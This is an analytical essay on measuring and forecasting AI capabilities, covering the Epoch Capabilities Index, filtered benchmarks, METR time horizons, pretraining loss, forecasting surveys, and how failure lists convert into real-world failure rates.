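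The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. It counts the original and repaired versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks. About 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version were faulty, so Epoch AI rescales scores on those tiers to make 57% the maximum, which turns a score of 40% into 70%. If a model has scores on both versions, only its score on the second enters the fit. This avoids counting much the same test twice, but it also means the two versions are linked only through other benchmarks.

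### Forecasts and accelerations

Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend by three years gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

To make that figure easier to interpret, they related capability to METR's time horizons and got 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because an extra 0.19 units doubles the time horizon.

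The estimated rate depends on the period covered. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers it to 0.42 units a year. Dropping benchmarks at random changes it less on average, giving a median of 0.54 and a range of 0.43 to 0.64. A forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to look for accelerations, by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If a forecaster initially thinks an acceleration has a 20% chance, a detection should raise that only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real one.

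In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, a factor of 1.95, which is just below the threshold of 2 for raising an alarm. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount at about the same time. This makes it less likely that the speedup is spurious, although both results rely on many of the same models.

Mowshowitz (2026) gives newer evidence of the same kind in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reporting METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Outsiders can check only part of the wider assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

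### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis designed its Progress Index to track capability on "one continuous scale", whereas its Intelligence Index is a weighted average whose scores change whenever the tests or weights do. The company's *AI Trends* page describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate across the company's own evaluations, so it is the same general kind of index as the ECI.

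The two indices differ mainly in their data. Epoch AI combines its own tests with outside leaderboards and scores that developers report, and takes each model's best result on each benchmark. This covers more kinds of work and a longer period, but the test conditions vary. Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under identical conditions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That should reduce the scatter around each link, but it also means that one company's choices about prompts, tools and marking affect every score.

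### Filtered benchmarks inside an index

The ECI includes sampled benchmarks such as GDPval and filtered ones such as Humanity's Last Exam, Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Its equation can account for much of a filter's effect. In the earlier example of a 1,000-item pool, the old model's rerun score and the new model's score give a slope of 1.3 for the link from the pool to the items failed once, and 2.3 for the link to the items failed five times. The index would treat these two sets of items as harder and steeper benchmarks, and both models could keep the capability estimates implied by the full pool.

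The equation can't represent failures that are specific to the filtering model. That would take an extra term:

$$\text{logit of score} = \alpha_b (C_m - D_b) - \delta_{mb}$$

$\delta_{mb}$ is positive for the filtering model, and perhaps for related models, and zero for all others. A higher difficulty $D_b$ lowers every model's expected score, so it can't represent a penalty on one model. Without $\delta_{mb}$, the fit may underestimate the filtering model's capability, overestimate the benchmark's difficulty, or treat the mismatch as noise. Since filtering models are usually among the best available at the time, an index that underrates them will overstate the next generation's improvement.

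The effect on a broad index is probably small. Suppose a filter makes a model look 10 ECI points weaker on one benchmark, and every benchmark has equal weight. A model with 20 scores loses half a point overall, while one with four scores, the minimum for inclusion, loses 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. The real loss should be smaller at first because, at a typical level of noise, a score near 5% carries only about a quarter as much information about capability as a score near 50%.

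Of the four filtered benchmarks named above, only Humanity's Last Exam has filtering models in the index, which excludes models released before 2023. One of those filtering models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also one of the two models that define the scale. If its score on the exam lowered its estimated capability by the equivalent of one point, its published score would still be 130, because the scale fixes it there. Each point would instead represent a larger gain in capability, so all measured progress would look about 5% slower. Comparisons between earlier and later rates of progress would not change.

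Neither Epoch AI's methodology page nor Artificial Analysis' trends page describes a test for failures specific to a filtering model. Ho and colleagues varied the anchor and the set of benchmarks, but did not compare filtered benchmarks with sampled ones. The closest check they ran compared benchmarks that AI companies report with benchmarks they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could explain.

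Refitting the index without Humanity's Last Exam would show whether GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 rise relative to models of similar capability. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so outsiders could try this on the data from their paper.

Filtering creates another problem when people and models share a scale. A benchmark such as HellaSwag was meant to be easy for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty number fits both. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same problem and gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This may help compare people with models, but it wouldn't capture failures specific to the model used for filtering unless one of the four abilities happened to match them.

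### Scales without natural units

A common objection to these indices is that their units mean nothing on their own, so an ECI of 150 can be interpreted only by comparing it with something else. Epoch AI accepts this but replies that differences between models and changes in the rate of progress are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, because in the equation a 10-point rise always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

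The reply answers the complaint about the scale's starting point and unit size, but is less convincing about the spacing, which depends on the choice of curve and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as their S-shaped curve, so the data do little to settle which curve is right. On their scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between may have made the later jump feel smaller, and that the data on early models are too sparse to be reliable.

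*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the spacing between models can change while their order hardly does. Zhu built a similar capability scale to measure how fast AI prices are falling for a given quality. The main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, which roughly halves prices annually. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of leaked answers kept the ranking of models almost identical (an agreement of 0.998) but changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that an estimated rate of progress is stable. Anyone who claims that the rate of progress has doubled should refit the scale with different benchmarks and report how much the ratio of the new rate to the old one changes.

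Some questions can be answered using only the order of the scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of open-weight models in days, by finding when a public closed model first reached the same Progress Index score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. The 31-point gap is hard to interpret, but the lag can be stated in days because Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Rescaling the index without reordering the scores would change the gap in points but not the lag in days.

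The lag can change a lot with a small difference in score, because the record for closed models rises in steps. If Kimi had scored slightly higher or lower, it could have matched a different model, released weeks or months before or after Fable 5.1. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the lag at release is better for comparisons over time. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. At their releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026.

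## Choosing a series to extrapolate

Once forecasters know how designers chose a benchmark's items, they still have to decide which record of past results to extend. A good series has four properties:

1. Its tasks come from the same population throughout, so a change in the results reflects a change in the models.
2. It has room above the current models, enough to last until the forecast date.
3. Its units mean something outside the test. A forecast that a score will reach 80% is of little use to anyone who doesn't know what a model scoring 80% can do.
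4. It doesn't depend on which models existed when someone built it.

Filtered benchmarks fail the fourth requirement by design. The main alternatives are sampled benchmarks, time horizons and pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text), but each also falls short of at least one requirement.

### Forecasts and outcomes in 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast scores on five benchmarks a year ahead. Epoch AI compared the forecasts of 421 respondents with the results. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, show the factor by which the odds of solving an item increased.

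| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Odds, forecast | Odds, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | × 2.9 | × 1.7 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | × 3.0 | × 8.5 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | × 4.6 | × 8.2 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | × 2.1 | × 2.2 |

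RE-Bench scores can't be converted to odds because they aren't percentages. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert.

The respondents did well overall. Many also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 70% to 87% of those ranges did, depending on the benchmark. Their largest error was on Cybench, partly because some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified did pass the forecast 88%, but later than predicted, between February and September 2026.

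In the same year, the odds rose by a factor of 1.7 on one benchmark and 8.5 on another, so a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's rate of increase to another.

None of the five benchmarks is filtered, so the survey can't show whether filtered scores are harder to predict. Other evidence is thin. Humanity's Last Exam overestimated first-year progress on its own benchmark by about 12 points, while professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a sampled benchmark, by 38 points.

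Like MATH, FrontierMath shows the danger of extrapolating from scores near zero. The best score was 2% until OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterward was about 10% too high.

Even the accurate forecast for FrontierMath is hard to interpret. Faulty problems in the benchmark's first version put the ceiling near 57%, so no model could have legitimately reached the 75% that Epoch AI's analyst had thought a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025. Measured against that ceiling, the odds rose 3.4-fold during the year instead of 2.2-fold. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, whereas Epoch AI measured o3 at 18.7%. Starting from 18.7%, and still measured against the ceiling, the odds rose 5.1-fold.

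OSWorld doesn't meet the first requirement, a stable set of tasks. Its designers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have kept editing the instructions. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web data. The scores behind the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% therefore come from two rather different tests.

The same respondents forecast AI companies' revenue less accurately, which suggests that people who can predict a benchmark score well may still not be able to predict its consequences. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that result. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but Epoch AI estimates that respondents with the right figure would still have forecast too little revenue.

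### How long a benchmark stays useful

Scores on a fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Understanding AI uses MMLU as an example. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores then rose quickly until GPT-4 and slowly after it, to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't go much above 93%. The flattening is weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly, because by 2025 they had only about three points left to gain.

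Raising a benchmark score from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in the odds of success. At the 2025 rate of progress on Cybench or OSWorld, that takes about two years. A five-year forecast based on such a benchmark would predict scores on a test that people will probably have stopped running by then.

Filtering only partly solves this. It lowers the starting score, but the added time is at the flat bottom of the curve, where scores are a poor measure of progress.

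Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks to find design features that delay saturation. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. Expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, perhaps because experts write harder questions. Keeping the test questions private gave no protection. This doesn't show that leaks are harmless, because better models will eventually saturate private tests too.

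A forecaster should therefore either expect to change benchmarks during a long forecast, and to face the problems of linking them, or choose a measure with no maximum score.

### Fitting a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, because there can always be a longer task. Its unit is also easy to understand. METR estimates each model's horizon by fitting a success curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

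$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%. Setting it to 80% instead gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If $\beta$ is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

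Kwa and colleagues reported a seven-month doubling time for the horizons of models since 2019. An exponential curve fitted their data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). In January 2026 METR released a larger version of the task suite, version 1.1, on which horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 4.3 months.

The choice between these rates matters a lot. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the question is when one will reach a working month of 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

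$$\log_2 \frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

At seven months each, that takes 24 months. At 4.3 months each, it takes 15.

### The 16-hour limit

METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its version 1.1 tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks near that length, and the suite has few long ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. So time horizons have a ceiling in practice, near which the estimates become very uncertain instead of levelling off.

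Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so the uncertainty about this one model spans more doublings than the increase from 16 hours to a working month.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that ran into the same limit. Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. But nearly all of the range between 15 and 40 hours lies above METR's limit, so version 1.1 can't measure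 how accurate the forecast was. A forecaster should pick a threshold that the test can measure, or say in advance what will replace the test.

METR published an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

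The new tasks give scores some room to rise again, but they meet the first requirement less well. A suite with longer and more open-ended tasks covers a different population of work, and the human completion times for its longest tasks are estimates. A forecaster needs models measured on both suites before joining the new results to the old trend line.

### How solid the doubling time is

METR's human times are also uncertain, because some tasks have few successful human attempts and others have none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would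 change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. That shift is tolerable in a forecast that spans several years.

METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. Recent models' horizons depend most on the hardest tasks, so their true horizons would be longer than measured and the doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

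### When real work gives a different answer

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's records of how agents perform on internal tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are estimates converted from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not direct METR measurements. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

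The choice of 80% accounts for much of this. OpenAI published success rates for delegated tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours, and two points are enough to fit METR's type of curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
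| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent rate, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, so they still reached 80% success only on short tasks. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks it was fitted to, and the mix of delegated tasks also changed over the period.

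Some delegated tasks may be impossible as described, which would lower the 80% horizon in particular. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR gives a similar reason for not reporting a 99% horizon, which a few broken tasks could distort.

Naam still has a point. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates on METR's tasks, but apparently not on OpenAI's work. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

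A forecaster who wants to know when agents can do a kind of work unsupervised would do better to measure the success curve on that work, at the reliability the job requires, and check whether the curve's slope is changing. They shouldn't extrapolate from METR's 50% horizon using its doubling time.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training for a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure the loss, a tester takes text that the model hasn't seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains:

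$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower loss is better. Researchers also call $L$ the log-perplexity, and perplexity is $e^L$.

Tracking language models' loss on text avoids several problems of benchmark scores. Nobody filters out the tokens that models predict well, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. Almost every token contributes some information, including those the model gets partly right. The loss does have a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows exactly how high that floor is.

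In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers to use in comparisons and shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction should underlie progress in everything else.

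*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37% on average (a geometric mean). A later model with a loss of about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

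That expectation is an attempt to give the units a meaning outside the test, and loss is weakest as a measure in that respect. Nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). People matched capabilities to loss values afterwards. A loss of 0.69 may bring another leap, but one observed leap at 0.76 is little evidence for it.

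### The bend in OpenAI's loss

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the faster rate and just over three years at the slower rate. A third option is to draw a straight line from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the 0.76 OpenAI had reached by November 2026. That line falls by about 0.04 a year, so the same drop would take just under two years.

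The third option makes sense if the bend marks the end of a delay. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up pretraining in the two years before the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power that had built up. A forecaster who extended the steep line would then be assuming that a one-time catch-up would continue at the same rate.

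This seems the most natural explanation to start from, though the published losses can't confirm it. More months of data would help, because a catch-up should slow once the backlog runs out.

The measurement could also explain part of the earlier flat stretch. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. Their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00, so a switch to longer tokens can hide progress. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

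The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph may be an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The data also come from OpenAI, whose own models write much of its code. If the test set includes such code, newer models may predict it unusually well, and the series would then depend on which models existed when OpenAI collected the data.

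### What loss leaves out

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and a list of its drawbacks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But most of today's models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks well, and loss doesn't measure what they gain from it.

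Anthropic's examples make the size of this gap clear. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

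From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI rose by 22 points while the loss stayed about the same. That gain equals about 19 months of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster using loss alone would have concluded in 2025 that progress had almost stopped.

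Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the loss without making a model more capable, by adjusting how they train it or format the test. Adding training code that resembles the test set would presumably lower it. This matters more for future data than for past data, because if companies agree to limits based on loss, they will have a reason to keep reported loss high. The series may then no longer measure what it did before the agreement. A limit could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous and which would make loss track capability less closely.

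Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable between companies, not the levels. Loss is therefore most useful as an early sign of how a company's next models will compare with its previous ones. Forecasters need a second series, such as a time horizon or a capability index, to cover what happens after pretraining.

### One company's trend or the whole field's

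Many forecasters plot only the best result at each date. This makes sense for predicting what the best model will be able to do, but it can make a change at one company look like a change in the whole field.

The 2024 speedup in the best score on the ECI, which Epoch AI puts at 90%, is an example. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, breaks the index down by company. The 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in 2024, but they did in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company sped up once, and the best score overall did not speed up twice to reach four times its original pace.

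nostalgebraist suggests that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. The more popular explanation for Anthropic's is that AI coding agents have started to accelerate AI research. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If each company gets a one-time increase in speed, a forecaster should extend the new slope as a straight line. If AI is speeding up its own development, the slope should keep getting steeper.

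OpenAI already had its reasoning-model jump in 2024, so a second speedup on the capability index there would favour the explanation based on coding agents. The 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence for that explanation, because catching up after two years of stalled pretraining would produce the same bend.

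## Using filtered questions to find weaknesses

Filtered questions are a poor way to track progress over time, but they are good for showing that a failure exists and what kind it is, even when an average over ordinary tasks hides it. Suppose a model misreads every clock face, and clocks matter in one task out of 500. Fixing the problem would raise the model's average score by 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice, but testing the model on twenty pictures of clocks would reveal the problem immediately.

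Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, considers difficult benchmarks closer to driving practice than to a driving test, because they expose weaknesses without reproducing any particular user's work. An instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres to find and correct mistakes, while an examiner checks how the learner drives under fairly normal conditions.

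### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark of this kind on 24 November 2026. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) consists of 544 simple prompts, some with images. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

The researchers began with social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They identified 23 narrow abilities from these and other examples and wrote new questions for each. Every question had to be easy to explain and easy for an ordinary person to solve, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. The exam has 136 families of four prompts, each with an original "seed" question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's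 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Five models also served as filters. A seed question qualified only if at least one of them got it wrong at least once in four tries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Flash-Lite, in the versions available in May and June 2026.

This is a mild filter, because five models with four tries each have 20 chances to make a mistake. If every answer independently had a 95% chance of being right, a question would have a 64% chance of qualifying. For Humanity's Last Exam, every model usually had to get a question wrong before it qualified. Here a mistake by one weak model is enough, so many questions may have qualified because Flash-Lite missed them, even though the stronger models always answered them correctly.

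Scores are therefore high. The best five of the 18 models tested get 96% to 98% of single attempts right. A stricter measure gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four prompts correctly in all four tries, 16 answers in total. The same five models average 85.8% on that measure, from a low of 80.5% to a high of 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A typical top model gets all 16 answers right in about 86% of families. If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would do so in only about 61%. The mistakes instead cluster in the remaining 14% of families, where the model still gets roughly four answers in five right. So these models can usually do the tasks they sometimes fail, and all five score 100% when they need to succeed only once in repeated tries.

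Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, though that figure depends partly on how many of the prompts involve images. A more informative result is that extra reasoning helps much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. An average score of 97% would not show either pattern. The second pattern suggests that the models often misread the image to begin with, and that thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

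Some categories are too small to support conclusions on their own. Causal reasoning has two families and arithmetic has three, so a model could pass all of them and still have a weakness there. The 85.8% figure is also not an estimate of how reliably models handle simple requests in general, because the researchers looked for questions that a model had already failed and that would be embarrassing to get wrong.

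### Weaknesses that close

Failures on filtered questions show weaknesses in the models of a particular date, which later models may not share. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions that test reasoning about space and time, social situations, and trick wording. Its designers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% in November 2025, according to an earlier version of the SimpleBench page. Claude Fable later scored 81.9%, compared with a human baseline of 83.7%.

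Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page explains that the human baseline comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. If individual scores typically varied by 10 points, an average over nine people would have a standard error of more than 3 points. The 1.8-point gap between people and Claude Fable is therefore too small to show which did better. o1-preview was 42 points behind people, far more than a small sample could explain. The weakness was real in 2024, but the result is now outdated as proof that AI lacks common sense.

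The designers of the ARC-AGI series look for whole kinds of task that are easy for people and hard for machines, and move to a new kind as machines catch up. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, wants to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles on grids. The winning score in ARC Prize's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize set the difficulty by testing people, who can solve all of the games.

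| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, company's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score under the standard setup, at 81.2%.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that, with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

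Much of the apparent weakness on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from models losing their earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup, because it compares companies' models on equal terms. But a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do should use the better result, since a customer could use the same settings. GPT-6 Astra also closed the efficiency gap with people, needing fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

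ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test the ability to invent new ideas, and plans to launch it in early 2027. The designers build each version around what machines still do badly, so first scores are likely to be low each time. A low first score would show that models have the new weakness, but not that progress had slowed.

### How often a failure happens

A list of failures doesn't show how often each one occurs. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults that engineers had found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

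How often a user encounters a failure also depends on how they use the model. Someone who never gives a model an image will never encounter the visual errors that dominate Humanity's First Exam.

A forecaster can get from a list of failures to a failure rate in two steps:

1. Find the types of failure. Run the model on filtered items, or have people try to break it, and group the failures by cause. Describe each type clearly enough that someone else could recognise a task where it might occur.
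2. Measure their frequency. Draw a random sample of the real tasks that the forecast is about, run the model on them, and count the failures of each type. Count failures that weren't on the list as well.

Suppose a travel insurer wants to know how reliably a model could process claims. The insurer tests it on 50 filtered items of each of three types, and then on 1,000 past claims drawn at random:

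| Type of failure | Failures on 50 filtered items | Claims where it could occur | Failures in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a photograph | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| Overlooking a "not" | 15 | 100 | 2 |
| Miscalculating a date | 5 | 300 | 15 |
| Anything else | | | 4 |

Date errors are the least common type on the filtered items, but they are the most common in the sample because so many claims involve dates. The overall failure rate is 2.7%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. If the insurer had used only the filtered items, it would have worked on photographs first.

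Twenty claims with photographs are too few to estimate the failure rate on such claims precisely. The insurer can test more of them and then weight the result by their share of all claims, a method Zhao also describes.

Suppose the insurer draws 200 claims at random from those with photographs, and the model misreads the photograph in 56 of them, or 28%. Claims with photographs are 2% of the total, so the model fails on about 0.56% of all claims because it misreads the photograph. Using the 80% failure rate from the filtered photographs would give 1.6%, nearly three times as high. If a car insurer had photographs in half its claims, and they were equally hard to read, it could expect the same model to fail on 14% of its claims for this reason alone.

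Random samples can miss rare failures. If a type of failure never appears in 1,000 sampled claims, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Deliberately searching for such failures is worthwhile when a single one would be very harmful.

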